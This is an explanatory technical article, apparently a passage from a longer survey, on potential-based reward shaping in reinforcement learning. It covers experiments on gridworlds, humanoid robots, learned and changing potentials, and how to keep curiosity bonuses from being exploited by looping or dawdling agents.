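| Early deaths, agent sees 5 × 5 cells | 18.7% | 43.0% | 58.2% |
| Final success, agent sees 7 × 7 cells | 76% | 93% | 61% |

"Early" means the first 500,000 of 3 million training steps, and each figure is an average over ten runs. The shortest-path potential sped up learning despite the extra deaths, because it led agents to the opening. The straight-line potential often pointed at the lava and brought no detectable gain over no shaping.

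Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried lowering the straight-line potential next to the lava. Early deaths stayed at 56%, and learning was no faster. An agent loses points when it enters a cell next to the lava but gets them back when it steps into the lava, so this potential cannot penalize death, although a task reward could. Raising all potentials above zero would make the agent lose points for stepping into the lava, but it would also reduce the reward for stepping into the goal.

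Agents did far worse when they received the same straight-line hint as a careless bonus, which gave points for progress but took none away for retreat. In 20 runs, ten on the lava task and ten on a task with a wall in place of the lava, no agent learned to reach the goal. The agents went in loops in almost every test episode. This is direct evidence that agents can fall into the exploit known from the bicycle example, and that the potential form protects against it.

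That protection was incomplete on the wall task when agents saw only 5 × 5 cells. Three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned the task, while all ten runs without shaping learned it. In the failed runs, an episode that timed out collected 2.5 to 2.8 points without discounting, compared with 2.1 for an episode that reached the goal. The reward for standing still seemed to be the cause, so Khabibullaev and Dandekar raised the potential by 1, which turned that reward into a penalty, but two of ten runs still failed.

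The cause is unknown. The network may have failed to learn the shaped values because they depend on the agent's position on the whole map, and the agent saw only a small part of it. Another possible cause is that the software rescales rewards during training. Wiewiora's equivalence has a counterpart for algorithms like PPO, but it is exact only without such rescaling.

### A running robot

Most studies that found faster learning with potentials used grids or other small problems. Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), tested potentials on a simulated two-legged robot that had to run and turn at commanded speeds. The policy controlled ten leg joints. The basic reward combined speed tracking with penalties for jerky movements, high torques and falls.

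Jeon and colleagues compared this basic reward with two ways of adding hints about posture. Three functions favoured an upright body, a body height of 0.60 metres, and straight, symmetrical legs. Used as direct bonuses, they rewarded the robot at every step for its current posture. Used as potentials, they gave the robot points only when its posture improved and took points away when it got worse. Jeon and colleagues tuned the weights for each version and trained it ten times with PPO, using 4,096 simulated robots at once.

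All three versions learned to run about equally well. Measured by the basic reward, the version with the potential form learned slightly faster and ended slightly higher. Its results were also much more consistent, with a variance between runs of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct bonuses and 2.03 for the basic reward alone.

Robots trained on the basic reward alone ran with their legs turned inward, which probably helped them avoid early falls but made fast turns harder. Both kinds of hint corrected this. The potential form could do so without violating policy invariance if the gait was a habit left over from early training and not the best policy under the basic reward.

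The direct bonuses influenced the final behaviour more than the potentials did. With direct bonuses, the robot's average body height was 0.596 metres, almost exactly the suggested value. With potentials, the robot departed from that value, averaging 0.639 metres, and earned more basic reward.

Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each hint from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. When the direct bonuses were large, the robot held its posture at the expense of running. The bonus for an upright body did the most harm, since a runner's body naturally sways and leans into turns. The potential form was far less sensitive to the weights. But by the published weights, even a tenfold potential was smaller than the 100-point penalty for a fall, so the experiment does not show what happens when a potential is larger than the reward or penalty for how an episode ends.

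Jeon and colleagues concluded that potentials help on such a robot mainly by making rewards easier to tune, since they sped up learning only marginally. They recommend the potential form whenever possible, because robotics rewards usually depend only on the current state and are easy to convert.

Their bonus did not strictly meet the theorem's conditions. They found that discounting inside the bonus made learning unstable, so they used a factor of 1 there and 0.99 in the learning algorithm, and they acknowledge that this gives up policy invariance. This leaves a direct bonus with 1% of the potential's weight, according to the formula for mismatched discount factors. For body height, that bonus has a weight of 0.01, compared with 2 in the version with direct bonuses. The violation was therefore small, and the experiment is still a reasonable test of potentials in practice.

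Later robotics work has produced mixed results. *MAPL* (2026), which learns rewards for walking robots from preferences, reports that removing the potential form from its method slowed learning and worsened final performance on all four tasks tested. But adding the potential form to two rival methods often made them level off early or become unstable. *MAPL* suggests that the rewards in those methods were too poorly structured to serve as potentials.

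*Beyond Pixels* (2026) points out that when robots handle objects, success and failure can be very close together, as when a robot drops an object at the last moment. This can make training with a plain potential unstable. The agent also gets no guidance where the potential is flat. The paper's method therefore adds milestones to the potential, with a bonus for each one reached.

More frequent shaping rewards are not always better. In *AtomicRL* (2026), rewarding completed subtasks led to better results than rewarding continuous progress under the paper's own training method. Frequent rewards helped while the robot still failed most of the time, but later they could lead it to pursue small local gains instead of finishing the task. *AtomicRL* therefore gradually reduces the weight of the shaping reward during training.

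## Does the guarantee survive when the potential is learned or changes during training?

The theorem of Ng and colleagues requires a fixed potential. Many methods change their bonuses during training, as *AtomicRL* does when it fades out its shaping reward, and some learn the whole potential while the agent learns the task. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the potential can change at every step without changing the optimal policies, provided that the program pairs old and new potential values correctly.

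Let Φₖ be the version of the potential in use when the agent arrives at its k-th state. The bonus for the step from that state, s, to the next one, s′, is

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s).

When the agent enters a state, the shaping reward adds that state's current potential. When the agent leaves, the shaping reward subtracts that same value, even if the program has revised the potential since then. Devlin and Kudenko describe this as taking the potentials of the states "at the time they were visited".

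The bonuses along a path then cancel as they do for a fixed potential:

[γΦ₁(s₁) − Φ₀(s₀)] + γ[γΦ₂(s₂) − Φ₁(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ₃(s₃) − Φ₂(s₂)] + …

Even if the potential changes during training, shaping adds only −Φ₀(s₀) to the return, as long as the potential stays within fixed bounds and is zero wherever an episode ends. The agent does not choose Φ₀, the first version of the potential, so every policy's return still shifts by the same amount.

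### When arrival and departure do not match

A program that stores only the latest potential will probably use it for both states and compute γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ₊₁(s). Suppose there is no discounting and the agent receives 5 points for entering a room with a potential of 5. While the agent is inside, the program lowers the room's potential to 4. The agent then loses only 4 points when it leaves, for a net gain of 1 point.

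If the potential climbs back to 5 while the agent is away, the agent gains 1 point from every visit. This could happen if the program raises the potential of rooms the agent has not seen for a while. An agent that loses less than 1 point of task reward per round trip would then do best to go in and out forever. This is the same exploit as the circling bicycle, even though each individual bonus is a difference of potentials. Under the correct rule, the agent loses 5 points on leaving, so it gains nothing from the visit.

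The opposite error makes an agent avoid places it needs to visit. If the program raises the potential from 5 to 6 during each visit, the agent loses a point every time it passes through the room.

A bonus that fades over time can contain the same mistake, as Bahrpeyma points out. Suppose the room has a potential of 10, everywhere else has 0, and the weight of the bonus falls from 1 to 0.9 while the agent is in the room. If the program multiplies the whole bonus by the current weight, the agent receives 10 points on entering and pays only 9 on leaving. The correct formula attaches the weight w to the potential:

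F = γwₖ₊₁Φ(s′) − wₖΦ(s).

The agent then loses the same amount on leaving that it gained on entering. In this example, the mistake does limited harm because the weight falls from 1 to 0 only once. Without discounting, the agent can gain at most 10 points from it over all of training. If the potential keeps rising and falling, the agent's total gain has no such limit.

### Potentials that never settle

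Devlin and Kudenko tested whether an agent can converge on a policy while the potential is still changing, which some researchers before 2012 thought was impossible. They used a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. The agent lost 1 point for each step and earned 100 for reaching the goal. Each time the agent entered a cell, the cell got a new random potential between 0 and 50. In another version, the random potential was between 0 and the cell's distance from the goal, so on average it rewarded the agent for moving away from the goal.

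In an experiment repeated 100 times, the agents learned the 41-step route within 1,000 episodes even though neither potential ever stopped changing. They took longer than agents without shaping because the potentials contained no useful information and added noise to every reward.

With several agents, shaping is guaranteed to preserve the game's equilibria, but it can change which one the agents reach. In another test, two agents could take a safe path worth 5 points or a risky one worth 10 if their next choices matched and −10 if they didn't. Without shaping, they learned the best joint policy less than 10% of the time. Random potentials made them learn it more often by changing what they tried. The agents never settled on mismatched choices, even when the potential favoured that outcome.

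A changing potential also breaks Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and starting estimates, because starting estimates cannot include later changes to the potential. Suppose the potential of a state rises from 0 to 5 during training, and the agent then takes an action that leads there. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting, the agent's estimate for that action rises by 0.5 more than it would for an agent with only the starting estimates. The estimates for the other actions do not change, so the two agents may now choose differently.

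### What the potential may depend on

A potential's value can change during an episode even when the potential function stays fixed. In the flag-collecting task of Ng and colleagues, the potential rose with each flag, but the state recorded which flags the agent had, so the potential was a fixed function of the state. The original theorem covers such cases. It also covers a potential that depends on the current step of a plan, if the designer adds that step to the state.

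Other potentials depend on things that are harder to add to the state. Bahrpeyma distinguishes several cases, in which the guarantee covers less and less:

| The potential depends on | Example | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| A clock | A weight that fades on a timetable | The task, with the time added to the state |
| A belief that each step updates | The estimated chance that a key is in each room | The task, with the belief added to the state |
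| The learner's own values | The agent's current estimate for each state | A much larger process that includes the learner |
| The full history | A trainer's impression of the whole run | Whole histories, with no ordinary state to refer to |
| Information from later training | An arrival value recalculated after the agent has left | Nothing, if the departure value stays as it was |

When the potential comes from the agent's own value estimates, the bonuses along a path still cancel if each state's potential is the same when the agent arrives as when it leaves. But the same step may earn 2 points today and lose 1 tomorrow because the estimates have changed. Describing this as one task with fixed rules would require including the agent's estimates and stored experience in the state. Bahrpeyma warns that a guarantee about this larger process does not imply that the original task keeps the same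 optimal policies, and adds that it is unclear whether the larger process even has fixed rules.

In practice, learning may not converge. The theorem compares the returns of policies, but an agent may never reach the best policy if its reward depends on the same estimates it is adjusting to fit that reward.

### Rewards recomputed from stored experience

Many algorithms keep a store of past steps, called a replay buffer, and train on each step many times. If the potential changes in the meantime, the stored bonuses are out of date. Suppose the store contains a lap in which the agent went from A to B and back, with potentials of 0 for A and 5 for B. Afterwards the program raises the potential of B to 7. Without discounting, the designer has these options:

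| Treatment of the stored lap | A to B | B to A | Whole lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the bonuses as recorded | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Recompute only the value on arrival | 7 | −5 | 2 |
| Recompute both values | 7 | −7 | 0 |

Recomputing only the arrival state's potential creates a profitable cycle that did not exist when the agent collected the experience. Bahrpeyma calls this mismatched recomputation, and no version of the theorem covers it.

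Keeping the bonuses as they were first computed is safe within a single lap, but less safe in a replay buffer that mixes steps from different episodes. Q-learning may combine a recent step into B, which earned a bonus of 7, with an old step out of B, which earned −5, and these bonuses don't cancel.

If the program recomputes both values for every stored step, all the bonuses come from one version of the potential, and the original theorem applies to that version. After the next revision, the agent faces a new shaped task with the same optimal policies but different values. For a table-based agent, the grouping of terms behind Wiewiora's result shows that raising the potential of B from 5 to 7 has the same effect as adding 2 to all of an unshaped agent's estimates for B. The agent can correct one such change from experience. Frequent changes may keep disturbing the estimates before they settle,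 and the theorem does not establish whether the agent will then learn the best policy. If the designer stops revising the potential and recomputes the values for all stored steps one last time, the original theorem covers the rest of training.

### The dispute over advice

An expert can often say which action is good without being able to put a number on each state. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan therefore let the potential depend on the action as well:

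F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. The bonuses still cancel along a path, but the remaining term is now −Φ(s₀, a₀), and the agent chooses its first action, a₀. The same holds in every later state, so shaping lowers the value of each action by a different amount.

Suppose one action is worth 10 and another 8, and the expert gives the better one a potential of 5 and the other 0. The shaped values are 5 and 8, so an agent that picks the higher value chooses the worse action even though the expert's advice was correct. Adding the potential back when choosing restores the values to 10 and 8. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) likewise states that the guarantee holds only if the potential no longer distorts the final action values.

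Even with this extension, advice can be hard to turn into a potential. If an expert gives the same action a potential of 1 in two neighbouring states, an agent that takes the action in both gets a bonus of 1 − 1 = 0 for the first step, so the advice has no effect on that step. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) proposed a way for experts to state the bonus they want and have the program find a potential that produces it.

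Call the expert's bonus H(s, a). While the agent learns the task, it also learns a second table, Φ, which estimates the discounted total of −H in the future. Once these estimates are correct, they satisfy

Φ(s, a) = −H(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′, a′)],

and rearranging gives

γE[Φ(s′, a′)] − Φ(s, a) = H(s, a).

Once the potential Φ settles, the average shaping bonus equals H, the bonus the expert asked for. For example, if H is 1 on every step and γ is 0.9, Φ settles at −10 and the agent receives a bonus of 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1.

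Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that this method keeps the optimal policy. They calculated that the shaped values differ from the original ones only by the initial potential Φ₀, so no correction is needed if Φ₀ is zero everywhere. They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid, with advice that rewarded every move right or down, towards the goal. An agent that received this bonus directly pursued the goal less as training went on, while an agent that received it through the learned potential reached the goal sooner than one without advice. The method also performed best of the variants they tried for balancing a pole on a cart.

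The rearranged equation gives a reason to doubt the guarantee, because once Φ has settled, the agent receives H itself, an arbitrary bonus that can change the best policy. The grid agents may have escaped the trap because their potentials were still changing during the 100 episodes of training.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the error in the proof (*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, 2020). The shaped and original values differ by Φ₀ only for the first state and action of the run. At a later time t, the sum of the remaining bonuses starts from the current potential, so the values differ by Φₜ(s, a), which depends on the action and is by then no longer zero.

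They confirmed the failure on a grid of four cells, with a reward of 1 at the goal, a discount factor of 0.3, and an expert who gave 1 point for every move away from the goal. If the start is in the corner opposite the goal, an agent next to the goal can earn 1 by entering it. It can also move back to the start, collect the expert's point, return for no reward, and repeat. This loop is worth 1 + 0.09 + 0.09² + …, or about 1.10, so going back and forth is better once the agent receives the expert's bonus in full. In the experiment, agents using the 2015 method did not learn the shortest route, even when they explored more.

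Adding Φₜ back when choosing an action fixed the method, and the agents then learned the shortest route despite the bad advice. But when the advice was good, they learned more slowly than agents without any. Behboudian and colleagues explain that the potential grows more negative as the agent learns about the advice, so the value it adds back is more negative than the values that earlier shaped its rewards, which discourages the recommended actions. In the long run, the correction also cancels the advice completely, because the shaped values contain the expected future advice and Φ is its negative.

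Their alternative, called policy invariant explicit shaping, leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its action values Q from the task reward and Φ from the advice, and picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on, the agent acts on the task reward alone, so advice can mislead it only for a limited time. (*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* describes this as shrinking the shaping rewards, but what shrinks is the influence of the advice on the agent's choices.)

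On the four-cell grid, agents using this method found the shortest route under bad advice and learned slightly faster under good advice. On the larger grid and the pole-balancing task, good advice clearly sped up learning. But the researchers chose C to suit the advice, so on the small grid they faded bad advice out over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. A designer who does not know how good the advice is cannot make that choice. The guarantee holds for any C, as long as the agent keeps exploring enough after the advice has gone, but bad advice can harm learning for longer if it fades slowly.

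The dispute does not affect Devlin and Kudenko's theorem, whose potentials depend on state and time, because such a potential lowers the values of all actions in a given state by the same amount.

### Potentials from the agent's own estimates

In place of a designer's estimate of the optimal values, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use the agent's own current estimates as the potential:

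Φ(s) = η max Q(s, a),

where the maximum runs over the actions and η sets the strength of the shaping. Programmers need to change only one line in a standard value-based algorithm. Each update uses one version of the potential for both states, so arrival and departure match.

The potential is computed from estimates that it also influences, so Adamczyk and colleagues had to show that the process converges. They prove that it does for table-based agents if η is between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The potential then converges to η/(1 + η) times the optimal values of the original task, and the agent's action values still rank the actions correctly.

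For positive η, this range is very narrow, with an upper limit of about 0.005 at γ = 0.99. In tests on 40 Atari games, however, the best overall setting was about 2, 400 times that limit.

An example with a single state shows why large values of η can prevent convergence and why they may work anyway. Suppose the agent is one step from the end of an episode, the last step earns 1 point, and η is 2. The potential subtracts twice the current estimate, Q, from the reward, so the target for the new estimate is 1 − 2Q. If each update replaces the old estimate with the target, the estimates run 0, 1, −1, 3, −5 and never settle. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update adds 0.1 × (1 − 3Q), and the estimate approaches 1/3, as the convergence formula predicts. The proof assumes full replacement, while neural networks learn in small steps. This may be one reason strong shaping worked on the games, but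 it is not a proof for neural networks.

The Atari agents trained for 10 million steps, with five runs for each game and setting of η. One comparison favours the shaped agents because it compares the best of six non-zero settings for each game with a single baseline without shaping. The comparison of settings across all the games is better evidence because it uses the same η for every game.

An earlier method by Grześ and Kudenko (2010) learns values on a simplified version of the state space, such as a coarse map, and uses them as a potential on the full state space. Bahrpeyma notes that methods of this kind need no knowledge from the designer. But until the agent finds its first reward, a value table that starts at zero gives a potential of zero everywhere, so the shaping gives the agent no guidance.

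### Potentials from a vision-language model

A model that understands images and text can supply hints before the agent has had any success. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) gives such a model two pictures of a simulated robot and a short goal, such as "Open a drawer". The model picks the picture that is closer to the goal or indicates that there is no difference. A smaller network is trained on these responses to score each picture, with higher scores for preferred ones.

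The program converts the score to a number between 0 and 0.9, which keeps it below the task reward of 1, and uses it as the potential. Every 4,000 steps, the vision-language model judges 20 new pairs of pictures, the network trains on them, and the program recomputes the shaping rewards in the replay buffer.

Müller and Kudenko tested the method on seven tasks with a robot arm, four at a table and three in a kitchen. The task reward was 1 for every step in which the object was in its goal position, and 0 otherwise. For comparison, they also added the learned score directly to the task reward. They measured the quality of the hints by checking the model's answers for 10,000 pairs of pictures per task. Always naming the first picture would have been right 49.5% of the time.

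| Task | Correct answers | Score as a potential | Score as a direct bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 59.4% | Faster than the task reward alone | Hindered learning |
| Open a window | 54.7% | Faster | About as fast as with the potential |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | Slightly better | Fell below the task reward alone |
| Open a door | 48.5% | Slightly better | Fell below the task reward alone |
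| Open a microwave | 75.3% | Faster | About as fast as with the potential |
| Turn on a burner | 70.2% | Faster | Hindered learning |
| Flip a light switch | 60.4% | Faster | Hindered learning |

On the button task, agents with the learned potential even reached the best policy sooner than agents with a detailed, hand-designed reward. Each method had only five runs per task, so small differences mean little. But the contrast between the last two columns fits the theorem, since both methods used the same kind of score and only the direct bonus could make a bad policy optimal.

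A further test on the door task replaced the model with a program that gave correct answers at a chosen rate. When every answer was wrong, the potential pointed away from the goal, and agents at first did worse than with the task reward alone. They still learned the task and overtook the agents without shaping by the end of training. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even a wrong potential may make the agent explore more. Shaping clearly sped up learning once at least 60% of the answers were correct.

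Bahrpeyma doubts that the guarantee is as strong as the paper suggests. Müller and Kudenko cite the theorem for changing potentials, but it concerns the potential's value at the time of each visit, and their program rewrites stored rewards afterwards. They also do not state outright in the published description that the program recomputes both potentials in each stored step. If it does, which is the natural reading, the agent solves a series of shaped tasks with the same optimal policies, and the original theorem covers each one separately. The argument still lacks a proof that the agent learns the best policy while the potential keeps changing. In these experiments the potential changed until the end of training, and Müller and Kudenko acknowledge that this may hinder convergence.

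### When a learned reward replaces the task reward

A learned score loses this protection if it replaces the task reward. The theorem compares the optimal policies for R + F with those for R, so it applies only when R stays in the sum. A replacement reward has the same optimal policies only if it differs from R in a harmless way, such as by a potential-based term, and that needs a separate proof.

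Suppose the network in the button task makes a mistake. It gives a score of 0.9 when the gripper hovers in front of the button and 0.3 when the gripper presses it, because the arm then hides the button from the camera. Over 100 steps without discounting, the two policies earn:

| | Hover | Press |
|---|---|---|
| Score replaces the task reward | 90 | 30 |
| Score is a potential added to the task reward | 0 | 100 |

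In the first row, hovering is the best policy, so better training will only make the agent hover more reliably. In the second row, the agent gains 0.9 for moving into position but loses it by the end of the episode, so the mistake can only slow learning.

Reward programs written by language models carry the same risk when they replace the task reward. Some methods write several such programs, train an agent with each, and keep the one whose agent performs best at the real task. This can catch a harmful reward only if the harm shows up in the test. The same is true of methods that keep the task reward and adjust an added bonus according to measured performance. None of the methods in Bahrpeyma's comparison both chooses its bonus this way and preserves the optimal policies exactly. In principle, a program could do both by using measured performance to choose among potentials.

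Designers often learn a reward because they cannot measure success directly, as with the simulated claw that people judged from video clips. In that case, there is no separate task reward to protect, and using the learned score as a potential would give every policy the same total reward.

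## Can curiosity bonuses be made safe from exploitation?

Researchers can make curiosity bonuses safe from exploitation, but the strongest guarantees come from bonuses whose total the agent cannot influence. These bonuses help only until the agent learns that it cannot influence the total.

A curiosity bonus is a kind of intrinsic reward, which an agent generates for itself, usually for encountering something new. The simplest kind counts visits, so the bonus for reaching a state is 1 on the first visit, 1/2 on the second and 1/3 on the third. Counting works badly when the agent rarely sees the same screen twice, so other methods reward surprise. In one, a neural network predicts what the agent will see next, and the bonus is its prediction error. In random network distillation, a network instead learns to reproduce the output of another network whose random weights never change. The bonus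 is again the error, which is large on unfamiliar screens. None of these methods requires knowing where the goal is, so they suit tasks for which nobody can write down a useful potential.

### Watching the screen

A bonus for prediction errors can keep an agent watching a screen of random images, because the images never become predictable. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) recounts how Burda and colleagues put such a screen, a television, into a simulated maze, and an agent with this bonus became "addicted" to watching it. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) mentions that a bonus for accurate predictions can make an agent sit forever in front of a blank wall.

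The same thing happened by accident to an agent learning to play Pokémon Red. Its programmer, Whidden, stored shrunken copies of the screens it had seen and gave it a bonus whenever the current screen matched none of them closely. Dharna and colleagues report that the agent soon left its starting room, as intended, but then stayed in a part of the first town with animated water, flowers and people walking about, because their movements kept producing new combinations. Whidden fixed this by requiring a larger difference before a screen counted as new. Dharna and colleagues warn that giving an agent more abstract observations, such as "there are flowers here", may only lead it to look for novelty at that level.

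An agent can also exploit a visit-count bonus in a world with no randomness. DoorKey is a small grid task in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth 1 point. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues added a bonus of α/n for the n-th visit to a cell within an episode, and each step spent waiting in a cell counts as another visit. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, an agent that has just entered a new cell earns 0.0125 by waiting one step. The delay lowers the discounted value of the goal by at most 0.005, so the agent does better to wait. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the same wait earns 0.0025 but lowers the goal's discounted value by at least 0.007 on a route of about 36 steps.

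### Why a curiosity bonus is not a difference of potentials

Without discounting, an agent that moves back and forth between two cells collects about 10.4 points from a visit-count bonus in 100 rounds and never loses any of them. With a fixed potential, the shaping rewards in each round would add up to zero. The visit-count bonus also changes each time the agent repeats the same step, which cannot happen if each state's potential is fixed.

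A potential that changes over time can, in a purely formal sense. Let F_t be the bonus at step t, and U_t the discounted total of all bonuses from step t to the end of the episode. Then

F_t = U_t − γU_{t+1},

so if Φ_t = −U_t, every bonus has the form γΦ_{t+1} − Φ_t. This is true of any reward whatever, including the one that made the bicycle go in circles. The telescoping sum from step t onwards leaves −Φ_t, which here is U_t, the bonus still to come, and the agent can increase it by watching the screen for longer.

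Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, therefore state a condition on what the telescoping leaves behind. For an episode of N steps, the average value of

γ^{N−t}Φ_N − Φ_t

must not depend on the action that the agent takes at step t. The changing potentials of Devlin and Kudenko meet this condition if the final potential is zero, because the program fixes Φ_t before the agent acts.

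### Taking the bonus back at the end of the episode

Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation, meets the condition by changing only the last step. The agent receives its bonuses as usual until then, and the last step pays

−(F₀/γ^{N−1} + F₁/γ^{N−2} + … + F_{N−2}/γ).

This takes back every earlier bonus, with interest to make up for the discounting. The last step's own bonus is simply dropped.

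Suppose an agent is in a room with a noisy television and an exit worth 8 points. Each step of watching earns a bonus of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Leaving at once returns 8. Watching for three steps and then leaving returns 0.729 × 8 = 5.83 from the exit and 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 in bonuses, for a total of 8.54, so the bonus makes watching first the better choice. The table shows the second plan under the plain bonus, this correction, and a later correction that subtracts each bonus after one step.

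| | Plain bonus | Taken back at the end | Taken back one step later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Watch | 1 | 1 | −0.11 |
| Watch | 1 | 1 | −0.11 |
| Leave | 0 | −3.72 | −1.11 |
| Discounted total of the bonuses | 2.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Return including the exit | 8.54 | 5.83 | 5.83 |

With either correction, leaving at once is again better, at 8 against 5.83.

The bonus also gives the agent no reason to change its plan partway through. After two steps of watching, the accumulated penalty is 1/0.81 + 1/0.9 = 2.35. If the agent leaves now, it receives that penalty. If it watches for one more step, it gains 1 and receives a penalty of 3.72 a step later, which together are also worth −2.35 now after discounting. This −2.35 comes from bonuses the agent has already received, so no action can change it.

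The proof holds only if episodes end and the bonuses do not depend on what the agent does later. Forbes and colleagues call such bonuses future-agnostic. Bonuses based on prediction error or random network distillation are future-agnostic, but empowerment, which rewards the agent for being in states where its actions can strongly influence the future, is not.

The bonus helps even though its total is always zero, because the agent is slow to learn this. Laud and DeJong's work on the reward horizon implies that late feedback is hard to learn from, and this method deliberately delays the correction that cancels the bonus for as long as possible. Early in training the agent seeks novelty as if it increased total reward, and later it learns that it does not. An agent that learned this immediately would get no guidance from the bonus.

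The delay can also mislead the agent. If most bonuses are positive, the agent may learn that the beginnings of episodes are good and the ends are bad, even though the goal is at the end. Forbes and colleagues therefore tried a normalised version, which subtracts the average bonus from each one so that the bonuses at both the ordinary steps and the final step average about zero.

### Taking back each payment sooner

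Generalized reward matching, from *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, lets the designer choose when each bonus goes back. The designer sets m_{t,i}, the share of the bonus from step i that the program takes back at step t, and the corrected bonus is

F′_t = F_t − Σ γ^{i−t} m_{t,i} F_i,

where the sum runs over the steps i up to t. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1 over the episode, and the program may not take a bonus back before paying it. Taking everything back at the last step gives the earlier method, while taking each bonus back at once leaves no bonus at all.

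Forbes and colleagues prove that these corrected bonuses leave the optimal policies unchanged, again for future-agnostic bonuses in episodes that end. They also prove that every potential-based bonus that meets their condition can take this form. With a delay of one step, the corrected bonus is F_t − F_{t−1}/γ, which is ordinary shaping with the latest bonus divided by γ as the potential. In the television example, a steady bonus of 1 becomes a penalty of 0.11 for each further step of watching.

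The table gives the average number of steps trained agents took per episode in DoorKey, where episodes had a time limit of 640 steps. "Failed" means the agent nearly always ran out of time.

| | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 35.9 | Failed |
| Plain bonus | 37.3 | 62.0 |
| Taken back at the end | 37.1 | Failed |
| Taken back at the end, normalised | 36.4 | 51.2 |
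| Taken back after ten steps, normalised | 36.8 | 38.0 |
| Taken back after one step | 36.2 | 35.7 |
| Taken back after one step, normalised | 36.9 | 37.5 |

In the right-hand column, where dawdling earns extra reward, the agent trained with the plain bonus reached the goal but wasted time on the way. The shorter delays removed nearly all of this waste. The agent whose bonuses were taken back only at the end still took 51 steps, although by the theorem the shortest route is its best policy. After 10 million training steps, it had apparently not finished learning that the extra novelty didn't increase its total reward.

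The results are also erratic. Taking bonuses back after one step without normalisation gave the best result in the right-hand column, but the same method failed completely when α was 0.02 instead of 0.025. Each figure seems to come from one training run with 16 parallel copies of the game, so chance may explain some of these differences.

A test with more runs used cliff walking, in which a table-based Q-learning agent must reach a goal along the edge of a cliff. Over ten runs, agents with plain random network distillation never learned to reach the goal because they kept exploring. Taking the bonus back at the end did not help until Forbes and colleagues normalised it, and then the agents did as well as those with no bonus. Agents don't need curiosity in a world this small, so the experiment only tests whether the method protects them from the bonus's harm. On a grid 50 cells long, agents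 using the normalised method earned significantly more than agents with no bonus, but none learned a reliable route.

### The penalty that grew to 10¹⁹

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which an agent must get past many dangers before it scores its first point. Random network distillation is a standard curiosity bonus for this game, but an agent can exploit it by seeking out risky situations, which keep producing unfamiliar screens. Researchers call this "dancing with skulls." The same group tested its methods on this game in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, and both did worse than the plain bonus.

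Taking bonuses back at the end of an episode failed because the penalty has to grow with each step to offset discounting. An episode can last 4,500 steps, and the bonus used a discount factor of 0.99, so a bonus of 1 point on the first step leads to a final penalty of 1/0.99⁴⁴⁹⁹, or about 4 × 10¹⁹ points. The researchers saw penalties of roughly this size in their runs. The agents immediately settled on standing still and never scored.

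The proof allows such numbers, since a penalty of 10¹⁹ points that comes 4,500 steps later is worth 1 point today. But a neural network that receives the penalty in a training batch cannot treat it as 1 point. Shorter delays worked better, and a one-step delay worked best but still scored significantly below the plain bonus. Behboudian and colleagues' fading method, adapted to shrink the curiosity bonus to zero by the middle of training, did well at first and then got worse as the bonus disappeared.

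### Correcting the bonus with the agent's own estimates

The paper's alternative is action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping, or ADOPS. It leaves a bonus alone unless the bonus would change which actions look good. The agent keeps separate estimates of the task reward and the bonuses it can expect. Write V_E for the expected task return of its current policy from the present state, Q_E for the return if it first takes a particular action, and V_I for the expected return in bonuses. Then let

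c = V_E + V_I − Q_E − γV_I(s′),

which is the bonus that would make the action exactly as attractive as the current policy. If the action is worse than the policy on task reward alone, the program reduces any bonus of c or more to slightly less than c. If it is at least as good, the program raises any bonus below c to c.

Suppose the agent's current policy in the room with the television is to leave at once. Then V_E is 8, watching for one step first has a Q_E of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, and the expected later bonuses are zero, so c is 0.8. A bonus of 1 for watching shrinks to just under 0.8, which makes watching slightly worse than leaving. A bonus of 0.5 stays as it is, because it only raises the value of watching to 7.7, still below 8.

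With ADOPS, the total bonus can therefore depend on what the agent does, which is impossible with potential-based methods. This works because ADOPS tailors the bonus to one task reward, as in the earlier case of a bonus that doubles the task reward. Reward matching would cancel that harmless bonus, while ADOPS with perfect estimates would leave it in place.

ADOPS doesn't require episodes, and it allows bonuses that depend on later actions. But its proof assumes that the value estimates are correct and that training ends only in what the paper calls stable policies. A policy is unstable if changing one action in one state gives a policy that is better under any mixture of the two. A competent learner should leave such a policy, so the assumption about stability is mild. Assuming correct estimates is much stronger, especially in a game where the agent has hardly ever scored. Until the agent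 has found the reward, it can't tell from its estimates which novelties are distractions.

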